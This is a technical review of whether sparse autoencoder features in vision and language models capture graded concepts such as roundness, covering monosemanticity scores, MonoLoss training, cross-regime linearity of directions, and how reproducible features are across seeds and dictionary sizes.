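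Removing a feature is also a poor way to look for a continuum. If a network stores position as an angle, as InceptionV1 seems to store curve orientation, changing the position means rotating the activation vector, whereas weakening one feature mostly shortens it. So we should expect a part of the bench to fade and reappear elsewhere whether or not the network has discrete positions. A better test would move the activation step by step from that of one real position to that of its neighbour, to see whether the part slides or jumps.

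The SAE may have created the bands too, because in theory a sparse code tiles a curved continuum even if the network has no boundaries there. A result from Miao and colleagues fits this explanation. For each dictionary size, they trained ten SAEs on different subsets of the data, matched their features and measured how similar the directions were. With eight active features, the average cosine similarity was 0.42 for dictionaries of 256 features, 0.30 for 512 and 0.21 for 1,024. They suspect that the same space can be tiled in many ways. If the network had a fixed set of positions, we would expect separately trained SAEs to agree more closely.

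Dora-VAE's positional encoding, which is applied to each point's coordinates before the network processes them, could also cause the stripes. Such encodings typically replace a coordinate with sine and cosine waves of several frequencies. For a height z between −1 and 1, the wave sin(4πz) is positive in four separate bands. A feature that followed this wave would produce stripes like those in the paper, even though the wave is smooth. Retraining the model with a different encoding would show whether the stripes depend on it.

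Miao and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how networks learn. If an activation is α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + …, where e₁ is the direction of the first feature and α₁ its strength, then a small change in the network's weights changes the activation by

(change in α₁) × e₁ + α₁ × (change in e₁) + …

Each input changes a feature's direction in proportion to the feature's strength on that input, so a feature learns its direction mainly from the inputs where it is strongest. Miao and colleagues suspect that a feature that began as a gradual scale would come to specialise in the top of its range. The argument isn't specific to position, so it should also apply to luminance, yet the luminance block in DINOv3 seems to follow the whole range. Miao and colleagues tested only one model and list images among the domains still to check.

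### Camera position is smooth but not straight

A property can vary continuously without having a direction of its own. In *SeeSE3*, a Google DeepMind paper, Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) looked in the activations of vision models for the camera's position and orientation, each specified by three numbers. They made three measurements, using video frames of rooms where only the camera moved.

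| Measurement | Result for DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| Overlap between a frame's nearest neighbours by camera pose and by activation | About 0.38 |
| R² of a linear map from change in activation to change in pose | −0.28 |
| The same, with a small nonlinear network applied to each activation first | About 0.65 |

The overlap was about as high as for models trained on 3D geometry. Frames from nearby camera positions therefore tend to have nearby activations, as they would on a continuum. But the linear map did worse than always guessing the average change. Chen and colleagues conclude that the features are curved, so the same camera movement changes the activation in different directions at different places. The small nonlinear network straightened the curve but could not do the same for raw pixels, so it was relying on structure the vision model had added.

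A negative R² is weaker evidence of curvature than it seems, because a linear map with hundreds of inputs can also fail by overfitting its training frames. The score of 0.65 is an average over three selected rooms. Across 707 scenes from the same collection, the method's score for DINOv2 was positive in 31 per cent and above 0.3 in only 3 per cent. In another collection, with cleaner camera measurements, the figures were 80 and 50 per cent.

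The team also trained the same vision model four times with identical settings on frames from one video. The overlap of neighbours stayed at about 0.38, but R² after straightening ranged from 0.08 to 0.35. If roundness behaves the same way, separately trained copies of a network could represent the same shapes as similar but differ in how easily a straight line can represent the range of roundness.

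The camera's rotation was easier to recover than the distance it had moved. In a large set of trials, 88 per cent had a positive score for rotation and 27 per cent for distance. A short movement near a small object can produce the same image change as a long movement near a large one, so the image alone does not determine the distance. Roundness is ambiguous in a similar way. A coin turned 60 degrees away from the camera has the outline of a 2:1 ellipse, so a network that represents the roundness of objects has to separate shape from viewpoint.

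### The number three in digits, fingers and spheres

A network might also store a property along one straight line for one kind of object and along a different line for another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) call each kind of image a regime in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They used four regimes for number: handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

Within each regime, they paired images of two with images of three so that the paired activations were as close as possible, which should leave number as the main difference. Let Δ be the activation for the image of three minus the activation for the paired image of two.

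- A model has local linearity if the Δs within each regime point in a consistent direction. The score is the average cosine similarity between each Δ and the mean of the others.
- It has global linearity if the mean Δ from one regime also matches the Δs in other regimes.
- Fragmentation is the share of comparisons between regimes in which the match is no better than for random pairs of images.

The researchers tested 46 vision models on ten changes, mostly in graded properties. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the match was significantly better than chance.

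| Change | Within a regime | Between regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dry to wet | 97.8 | 18.3 |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8 | 44.7 |
| Two to three | 100.0 | 46.9 |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0 | 68.5 |
| Bright to dark | 99.5 | 77.2 |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 |
| Young to old | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| Dog to horse | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All tests | 99.1 | 52.2 |

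Almost every model had a direction for each change within a regime, but only about half of the comparisons between regimes showed any transfer. Brightness and sunshine transferred relatively well. This result, from a team at the University of Tübingen and KAIST, gives some independent support to Goodfire's finding that DINOv3 represents lighting the same way on different objects.

The rows are not strictly comparable. The team used 30 images per value in each regime for properties such as wetness and about 150 for dogs and horses. The threshold for significance was also stricter for properties with more regimes. A test with fewer images and a stricter threshold is more likely to miss a weak match, so some of the apparent fragmentation may be due to the amount of data.

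Two regimes can match significantly and still have different directions. Dividing the score between two regimes by the local score of the regime being tested gives a rough estimate of the cosine similarity between their mean directions. In a CLIP model, the direction for dots scored 0.29 on spheres, whose local score was 0.72, so the two directions are about 66 degrees apart. The directions for dots and fingers are about 81 degrees apart, close to perpendicular. All twelve comparisons in this model beat chance, so its fragmentation is 0, but it still has several directions for "one more than two".

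The results vary widely between models. In a vision transformer trained to classify images, eight of the twelve comparisons for number were no better than chance. In SigLIP, which learned from images and text as CLIP did, the number directions for dots and spheres are only about 45 degrees apart. Captions may help, since people use the word "three" for fingers and digits alike. But text is not always necessary, since MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and its clean-to-dirty directions for kitchens and rooms are only about 28 degrees apart.

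For all ten changes, models with stronger local linearity also tended to have stronger global linearity. Sonthalia and colleagues see a trend towards representations that don't depend on the regime, but they don't claim that one kind of linearity causes the other.

### Round coins and round buildings

If roundness were fragmented, the change from an oval coin to a round one would have a different direction from the change from a square building to a round one. If the two directions were 66 degrees apart, like those for dots and spheres in CLIP, a feature aligned with the coin direction could reconstruct only about 16 per cent of the squared length of the change for buildings. An SAE would then probably learn separate features for round coins and round buildings.

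This splitting differs from tiling because it divides the objects instead of the range of roundness. The coin feature could rise smoothly over the whole range and still give no information about buildings. It would have one meaning if that meaning is "how round this coin is", but it would not be a feature for roundness in general.

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a direction transfers when the visual evidence stays the same. Dogs and horses keep their characteristic shapes in photographs and sketches, and age shows as wrinkles on both faces and hands. Coins and plates both have a circular outline, so roundness may transfer between them. But a round tower seen from the street has straight sides. Its roundness shows mainly in the shading of the walls and the curve of the roofline, which a network could easily learn as a different feature.

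A shared direction would not guarantee a common scale. When the team used a direction from one regime to classify images in another, they first estimated the new regime's midpoint from five images of each value. An SAE feature has no such adjustment, so if buildings generally lie further along the roundness direction than coins, the same feature strength could mean "fairly round" for a coin and "not round at all" for a building.

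The experiment also compares only two values of each property. Even if the direction from squares to circles were consistent, a rounded square could lie on the straight line between them, on an arc, or very close to either end. Local linearity in this sense is therefore compatible with both a continuum and two discrete states.

### Differences that could explain the disagreement

Differences in method alone could explain much of the conflict. Fel and colleagues used blocks, which can represent a continuum, and searched for the ones whose activations varied smoothly with the light. Miao and colleagues used an SAE with few active features, which tends to divide a continuum, and measured how abruptly the output changed as the activations changed. A network could produce both results if it encoded a property smoothly and its decoder then turned small changes in that encoding into abrupt changes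 in the output.

Measuring the activations before applying any dictionary would remove this difference. Let h(r) be the activation for a shape of roundness r, and suppose r increases in small equal steps of size δ. If the network represents roundness as discrete states, the distance ‖h(r + δ) − h(r)‖ should be close to zero for most steps and very large for a few. If it represents roundness continuously, the distances should be similar. The directions of successive changes in h would also show whether the activations follow a straight or curved path.

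Light and position also differ as properties. Light is an amount that starts at darkness, so a longer activation vector can naturally represent more of it. Position has no such starting point, and Dora-VAE must encode it precisely enough to rebuild a surface. The model also adds random noise to its vectors, which limits how many positions a single direction can distinguish. Several repeating features can together distinguish many more, much as a few digits can specify many numbers. Classifying photographs seldom requires such precision about roundness, so a classifier would benefit less from this kind of code.

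Finally, the networks had different inputs and tasks. Dora-VAE receives encoded coordinates and predicts which parts of space are solid, while DINOv3 learns from photographs. Even among image models given the same pictures, the directions for dots and fingers were nearly unrelated in one network and partly shared in another. Roundness could therefore be represented as a single smooth scale in one vision model and as a set of separate scales, or a curve, in another.

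## How monosemanticity is scored on natural images

Photographs don't come with measurements of roundness, so researchers who train SAEs on natural images seldom check whether a feature's strength follows a graded property. They usually check whether the images that activate the feature look alike, which lets them score thousands of features without labels. But a feature's single meaning could be defined as a value, a variable or a category, and this method favours some of these definitions over others.

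### Top images and the rest of the range

Researchers usually judge whether a feature is monosemantic by looking at the images that activate it most. Experiments with volunteers make this less subjective. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) describe one by Zimmermann and colleagues in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Participants saw the nine images that activated a neuron most and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two further images also activated it strongly. The neuron's score was the percentage of correct choices.

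This test suits a graded concept fairly well. Someone who has seen nine circles and nine jagged shapes can pick the rounder of two new shapes, and the feature's score doesn't drop because it covers a wide range. But the experiment cost $12,000, so Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images are. The program agreed moderately well with people on the early layers of an image classifier, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

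They also made the task harder by using test images that activated the neuron or direction less strongly, and the program's accuracy fell. The top images are therefore less informative about a feature's weaker activations. For example, a roundness feature and a feature that responds only to circles would both have near-perfect circles as their top images, so those images could not distinguish the two.

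Kondapaneni and colleagues concluded from an experiment with handwritten digits that top images give an incomplete explanation of a concept. They compared two versions of a network, one 94 per cent accurate and the other 98 per cent. The top images for the two versions' concepts were practically indistinguishable, because the differences lay in the weaker concept strengths. SAEs and clustering did no better.

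Weak activations can also reveal that a feature is less pure than its strongest activations suggest. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows the strongest, middle and weakest activations of features from SAEs trained on CLIP. The images that activate one feature most strongly show polar bears and ice, but those that activate it more weakly include sports and food.

Clustered compositional explanations, which La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco introduced in 2023, automatically describe more of a neuron's activation range. An ordinary compositional explanation is a logical formula, such as "plate or clock, but not wheel", that matches the places where a neuron is highly active. The clustered version divides the neuron's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. For a roundness feature, this could show whether the weak activations come from ovals or from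 something unrelated. But each label in a formula is either present or absent, and the clustering sets the boundaries between ranges, so a smooth scale would still come out as a list of separate concepts.

### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduces a score, calculated in three steps, that uses every image in a large set instead of a fixed number of top-activating images.

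1. Rescale the feature's strengths so that the lowest in the set is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result aₙ for image n.
2. Pass each image through a separate vision model, usually DINOv2, to get an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image. Let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images n and m.
3. Average the similarities over all pairs of different images, giving each pair the weight aₙaₘ:

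MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

The score lies between −1 and 1 and is high when the images that strongly activate the feature resemble one another. Suppose two koala pictures have strength 1 and a similarity of 0.9, and a car picture has strength 0.2 and a similarity of 0 to either koala picture. The score is 0.9 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.64. A weak response to an unrelated image lowers the score, but less than a strong response would.

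The team scored neurons in CLIP and the features of SAEs trained on it. The table gives results for the last layer. The SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct the activation from the first few features alone. The columns give the dictionary's width relative to the layer's.

| Score | Original neurons | SAE, 1× | SAE, 4× | SAE, 64× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest, DINOv2 embeddings | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
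| Average, DINOv2 embeddings | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Average, CLIP embeddings | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

About 90 per cent of the SAE features scored higher than the original neurons, even without a wider dictionary. The best features were very specific, such as one for close-up pictures of koalas.

But the formula probably exaggerates the difference. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, rescaling gives the average image a strength of about 0.5, so a pair of top images counts only about four times as much as an average pair. A set of 50,000 images contains 1.25 billion pairs, and the top 16 images form only 120 of them, so the neuron's score will be close to the average similarity of random images, whatever its top images show. An SAE feature is zero for most images, so the few images that activate it determine its score. The results fit this explanation, since the original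 neurons in the last layer have almost identical scores, with a standard deviation of 0.0002.

The perfect scores in very wide dictionaries should also be read with some caution, because the average feature in the 64× dictionary is active for only about 20 of 50,000 images. If a feature is active for just two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, so two near-copies of one photograph would give 1.00. Two very different photographs could give a negative score, and the lowest score in this dictionary was −0.12.

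Allowing fewer active features raised the average score but made the reconstruction worse. In an SAE 16 times as wide as the layer, cutting the number of active features per image from 50 to one raised the average from 0.07 to 0.37, but lowered the share of variation that the SAE reconstructed from 75 to 31 per cent. With one active feature, an SAE has to tile any curved continuum, as the example of atoms on a circle showed. The setting with the best average score is therefore the most likely to cut a graded concept into pieces.

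### The check against human judgement

To check the score, the team showed people the top 16 images for each of two neurons or features and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Seventy-one participants judged 1,000 pairs, and each pair received three answers. The majority answer matched the score for 82.8 per cent of pairs. Agreement was 57 per cent, barely above chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8.

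This is good evidence that the score tracks how similar the top images look to people. It is weaker evidence that the score tracks meaning, because participants were asked about similarity. If the top images for a roundness feature were coins, wheels, plates and balls, most people would probably choose the koalas as more similar. Participants also didn't see images with weaker activations, although the score includes them.

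A feature with a high score doesn't necessarily have a narrow effect on a network's behaviour either. When the team strengthened a golden retriever feature in a model that answers questions about images, the answer could mention any kind of dog. They suggest the part of the model that writes the answer may not distinguish breeds well.

### What a roundness feature would score

The following calculation, which is original to this reference, applies the score to an idealised set of shapes whose roundness r is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The similarity of two shapes is 1 − |difference in r|, so identical shapes have similarity 1 and the two extremes have similarity 0. The set also includes pictures without shapes, for which every feature is zero.

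If a feature is equally active over a slice of width w, two shapes in that slice differ by w/3 on average, so the score is 1 − w/3. If the feature's strength equals the roundness r, rounder shapes count for more and the weighted average difference is 4/15.

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Equally active for the lowest and highest eighths of the range | 0.54 |
| Equally active for every shape | 0.67 |
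| Strength equal to r | 0.73 |
| Strength equal to r² | 0.79 |
| Equally active for one quarter of the range | 0.92 |
| Equally active for one tenth of the range | 0.97 |

The score correctly ranks the feature that mixes very angular and very round shapes last. But it gives a lower score to a feature that measures roundness exactly than to one that is active for a quarter of the range and cannot distinguish the shapes within that quarter. Replacing the exact feature with four such quarter-range features raises the average score from 0.73 to 0.92, so feature splitting looks like an improvement even though no single feature tracks roundness any more.

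A feature with strength r² scores higher than one with strength r because it gives less weight to the middle of the range. The score approaches 1 as the slices become narrower. Under this score, one meaning therefore amounts to nearly one value, as in Kondapaneni and colleagues' argument from roundness.

Narrower slices would also score higher with other measures of similarity if similarity falls steadily as the difference in roundness grows. How much higher they score depends on how quickly similarity falls.

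### How far this applies to real embeddings

Two round objects can differ in colour, material, background and use, so roundness may contribute very little to their similarity in a real embedding. Suppose an image set contains equal numbers of coins, wheels, plates and balls, each kind covering the full range of roundness, r. Let the similarity of two images be 0.1 × (1 − |difference in r|), plus 0.5 if they show the same kind of object. Each of the following features has the same activation on every image it responds to.

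| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| All four kinds of object, whole range of roundness | 0.19 |
| All four kinds, one quarter of the range | 0.22 |
| Coins only, whole range | 0.57 |

Dividing roundness into slices now hardly changes the score, but separating coins from the other objects triples it. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for embeddings that mainly reflect the kind of object. With such an embedding, a "round coin" feature would score higher than one for roundness in general, and splitting the concept by object, as in the experiments on number, would raise the score more than splitting its range.

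Some evidence suggests that the score penalises breadth in practice. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which introduced the score, describes a Matryoshka SAE trained on iNaturalist photographs of living things. The sizes of its feature groups matched the number of categories at each level of biological classification, from kingdoms down to families. The preprint reports an average score of 0.06 for the first group and 0.24 for the last, whose features also tended to respond to more closely related species. Yet "plant" has one meaning just as "oak" does, so part of the difference may reflect breadth instead of mixed meanings.

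These were categories, not degrees of one property. A direct test would render shapes of known roundness, measure how their DINOv2 similarity falls as roundness changes, and put the result into the formula. It would also need more than one embedding, because the baseline depends on which is used. The original neurons average 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with CLIP, so a score of 0.5 is far above the baseline with DINOv2 but close to it with CLIP.

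### Training features for a higher score

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues turned the score from a measurement into a training objective, which they call MonoLoss. Comparing every pair of images is too slow for training, so they rewrote the formula. If hₙ is the embedding of image n, scaled to length one, then

MS = (‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² − Σ aₙ²) / ((Σ aₙ)² − Σ aₙ²)

The sums now run over single images. Squaring them produces every pair, including each image paired with itself, and subtracting Σ aₙ² removes the self-pairs. The score is unchanged, but computing it for 50,000 images takes 0.9 seconds instead of 18.8 minutes.

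The training loss is the usual loss plus λ × (1 − average score), where the average score is computed on each batch of images and λ sets the weight of the added term. The tests covered four types of SAE on three vision models. For one type trained on CLIP, the average score rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variation explained by the reconstruction fell by less than one percentage point. That type gained most on a vision transformer trained with class labels, where the average score rose from 0.245 to 0.646.

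Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also measured class purity, the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common class. Purity rose in all 12 combinations of SAE and vision model, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723. Purity is a useful check because it does not depend on an embedding, but like the similar measure in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, it favours narrow features. For example, a feature that is active for a single image has a purity of 1.

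In some settings, raising the scores of some features harmed others. With embeddings from SigLIP2, the strongest pressure towards higher scores left nearly 40 per cent of the features with a score of zero. The team also used MonoLoss to fine-tune an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They compared two units with the same rank by score, one trained with MonoLoss and one without. The first was active for 73 images and the second for 2,837. Even the smaller test set in CIFAR-10 has 1,000 images per class, so the first unit covered at most a small part of any class.

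This may be desirable for a feature that should detect cats and sometimes responds to cars. For a graded concept, the same pressure can distort a correct scale. Strengthening the response to an image raises the score only if the image's weighted average similarity to the other activating images is higher than the score. In the idealised set of shapes, with strength equal to r, this is true only for r between about 0.47 and 0.92. MonoLoss would therefore strengthen the response to fairly round shapes and weaken it for the least round and the roundest, including perfect circles. Unless the reconstruction term counteracted this, the feature would drift from measuring roundness towards detecting shapes within that range.

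The score cannot show whether a feature's images vary because the feature responds in error or because the concept varies by degree. The polar-bear feature's response to food is probably an error and a roundness feature's weak response to an oval is correct, but both lower the score. The paper's examples are categories such as cats, jellyfish and ships, for which similar images at every activation strength are a reasonable goal. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only as reliable as the embedding it uses and suggest combining several models.

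### Lower scores for vision than for language

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) compared image and text scores for the same features. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, and selected the features that had a recognisable meaning in both images and text. They then used SigLIP2 embeddings to score the image regions and the words that activated each feature separately. The table also includes their own structured SAE.

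| Layer | Images, standard SAE | Images, structured SAE | Text, standard SAE | Text, structured SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.510 | 0.546 | 0.872 | 0.896 |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.534 | 0.868 | 0.903 |
| 15 | 0.492 | 0.518 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.501 | 0.862 | 0.875 |

At layer 15, the standard SAE scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Liao and colleagues take this to suggest that single-meaning features are inherently harder to learn in vision. They attribute the difficulty to the standard SAE treating image patches like words, with no information about which patches belong to the same object. A feature for one object may then respond to unrelated patches that share a low-level property, such as colour, with that object.

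The structured SAE groups nearby patches that the model's attention links. Training encourages patches in the same group to share features and each feature to be active in few groups. This raised the image score at every layer in the table, but the gap with text at layer 15 narrowed only slightly, from 0.377 to 0.363.

Even that gain may come from a change in which features the table includes. The structured SAE had far fewer features that were meaningful in both images and text, and more that were meaningful only in images. At layer 15, the image-only features scored 0.479 with the standard SAE and 0.441 with the structured one. The average image score across both kinds, weighted by the number of features in each, was 0.488 for the standard SAE and 0.473 for the structured one. The structured SAE's average was also lower at layers 10 and 20, and higher only at layer 5. The experiment therefore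 gives little support to the idea that missing spatial structure explains the gap.

A simpler possibility is that the two scores have different baselines. The average similarity of random images depends heavily on the embedding, as the results for DINOv2 and CLIP show, and random pieces of text may be more similar on average than random image regions. The text in this experiment also came from a model prompted to describe each image in one concise sentence, so its wording was probably quite uniform. A feature that responds to "dog" can activate on exactly the same word in hundreds of captions, but hardly ever on the same patch in two photographs. Scoring random pairs of images and random pairs of captions would show how much of the gap the baselines explain.

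Graded properties might contribute as well. In one example, the target region is a hat, and the standard SAE's best-matching feature also responds to the wearer's black suit. Liao and colleagues count this as noise, probably due to the similar colour. But they chose the feature because its active patches overlapped most with the hat, which does not establish that it represents hats. If it responds more strongly to darker patches, it may have one meaning that applies to both the hat and the suit. Varying the brightness of the clothes while keeping their shape fixed would distinguish a faulty hat feature from a working darkness feature.

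## Whether the boundaries and the number of features repeat

If an SAE divides a graded concept into pieces that are real units of the network, other SAEs trained on that network should divide it into the same pieces, even if they start from different random weights or have larger or smaller dictionaries. Two networks that have learned the same concept should also divide it in the same places.

Suppose two dictionaries cover circularity from 0.5 to 1.0, one with three equal bins and the other with four. We can measure how well a bin from one matches a bin from the other by dividing the range they share by the range they cover together.

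| | 0.500–0.625 | 0.625–0.750 | 0.750–0.875 | 0.875–1.000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500–0.667 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.667–0.833 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.833–1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

Each outer third has a fairly close counterpart among the quarters, but the middle third has none because it overlaps two quarters equally. The first dictionary groups the 2:1 ellipse (roundness 0.84) with the circle, while the second groups it with the square (0.79). Kondapaneni and colleagues expect such partial overlaps when two models share roundness but their dictionaries divide it differently.

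Researchers usually compare the directions of atoms instead of the ranges that features cover. A common rule counts two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. This rule is too lenient to detect the mismatch in the table. If a network stored the range evenly along a quarter circle, with an atom at the centre of each bin, the atom for the middle third would be 11 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, a similarity of 0.98. On a full circle, any two sets of four or more evenly spaced atoms would pass, however far one set is rotated. Two dictionaries can therefore score high even when their boundaries differ, and a low score points to a larger disagreement than shifted boundaries on a simple curve.

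### Different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. They worked with language models, mainly the small Pythia 160M, and trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one of its layers.

Features have no fixed order, so the first feature of one SAE need not correspond to the first feature of another. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoders' directions and once on the decoders'. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

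Two SAEs for Pythia shared 42 per cent of their features. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, each had about 131,000 features and shared 30 per cent of them. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was 0.10. Given only that description of the feature, a language model could tell with 86.5 per cent accuracy whether it was active in a passage.

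Vision models show a similar problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several vision models four times each, changing only the seed. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 when features from different runs were matched as closely as possible. In one example, the closest match in another run to the second most important feature for the class "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58. As a first approximation, the team took the average to mean that half the features reappear with a new seed and the rest are replaced by unrelated ones. But the average would be the same if every feature's direction had turned by 60 degrees, so it doesn't give the share of features that repeat.

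*Archetypal SAE* addresses this instability by requiring each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. Fel and colleagues report that this approach makes SAEs about as stable as older methods such as clustering, without worsening reconstruction.

Stability of this kind is necessary for real units but does not prove that they exist. If we cluster evenly spread circularity values into three groups, we should get roughly the same thirds every time, because the range has two ends. If we use four groups, we should get the same quarters. The boundaries would then repeat across seeds but not across dictionary sizes. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection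 for the Gemma 2 language models. They suspect that the shared seed helped an earlier study to match features between layers.

### Unstable features in a stable space

A feature that does not reappear in another SAE may still belong to a group of features that does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 features each. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7.

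The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the runs. 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those for Pythia, because the model and dictionary width were different and the test ignored the encoder.

When the team repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the stable features almost disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability therefore gives information about what the network has learned that a plausible description doesn't.

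The team then looked at the unstable features as a group and found the main directions along which these atoms vary in one SAE. The same directions described the unstable atoms of other SAEs almost as well. We would expect this if each run covered the same concept manifolds with different tiles.

An experiment with artificial data supports the idea. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions. SAEs recovered the other 80 directions in nearly every run, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time.

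Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain that low figure. If each run had placed four evenly spaced atoms in the plane, every atom would have had a match at 0.7. If each run had placed one atom there at a random angle, the atoms would have matched about 25 per cent of the time. The SAEs probably placed few atoms in the plane, or learned atoms that combined directions inside and outside it.

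The space that the team found in GPT-2 is also much larger than this plane. The unstable atoms there spread over the equivalent of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. In the smallest GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, this would be more than 450 dimensions for some 1,600 features, while a circle needs only two. A space that large could contain many curved concepts, but the measurement does not isolate any of them. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that this mechanism accounts for every unstable feature.

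### Wider dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in a language model in 2023. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, which responded to letters, to digits and to encoded text. Nothing lies between a letter and a digit, so these pieces have natural boundaries. Splitting alone therefore does not show that a concept varies continuously.

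In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues measured splitting in the Gemma Scope SAEs with another concept with clear boundaries, the first letter of a word. They trained a simple classifier to recognise, for example, words that begin with L. The classifier used the strength of one SAE feature at first, and then of more. If a second feature improved its score by more than a set amount, they counted the concept as split. The score for L rose sharply when they added a second feature, but the score for N hardly changed. Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active features per input.

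They also measured feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that begin with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature does. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption. First letters are discrete categories, so absorption doesn't require a continuum either.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would find canonical units, which they define as a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

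Their first method, SAE stitching, moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one.

1. For each feature in the larger SAE, find the most similar atom in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma), add the feature. In the GPT-2 SAEs, such features tended to lower the reconstruction error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed.
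3. If the similarity is above the threshold, adding the feature tends to raise the error, because the SAE then represents the same thing twice. Swap it, together with any related features, for the matching group in the smaller SAE.

Both steps improved the reconstruction on average. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, and the larger ones used some of their extra features to represent old information in a new way. Stitching could separate these two effects for roundness. If a larger SAE cut the same quarter circle into four pieces instead of three, its atoms would be close to the old ones, so they would go into the group for swapping.

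Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imagined network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can represent each input with two active features, one for the colour and one for the shape. With nine features, it can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and needs only one active feature per input. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

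Their second method splits such combinations by training another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. A feature for Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They think larger dictionaries are unlikely to arrive at canonical units, and that researchers should choose the size that suits the task.

The number of roundness features might rise for several reasons. A wider dictionary might divide the range of roundness more finely, or it might replace "round" with "round and red" and "round and blue" without dividing the range. Both would look like splitting if we only counted the features that respond to round things.

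Boundary positions would help distinguish a true hierarchy from arbitrary cuts. In a hierarchy, the pieces in a wider dictionary should fit inside those in a narrower one, as letters and digits fit inside base64. The quarters in the circularity example do not fit inside the thirds, since the quarter from 0.625 to 0.750 crosses the boundary at 0.667. But sixths would fit inside the thirds even if the cuts were arbitrary, so a test needs several dictionary sizes.

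### The number of clusters in one neuron

The number of pieces can also depend on a setting other than dictionary size, such as the distance threshold that O'Mahony and colleagues use when clustering a neuron's top images. Their method repeatedly merges the closest groups and stops at the threshold, which is normally 15.

The neuron for underwater scenes and scuba divers had two clusters at thresholds from about 14 to 17, and one above that. Another neuron responded to apples, sports scenes and three images of net-like patterns. It had three clusters at a threshold of 15, but two from about 16 to 28. The split between apples and sport therefore persisted over a much wider range of thresholds than the split between underwater scenes and divers, as we would expect if apples and sport are unrelated but underwater scenes and divers are related.

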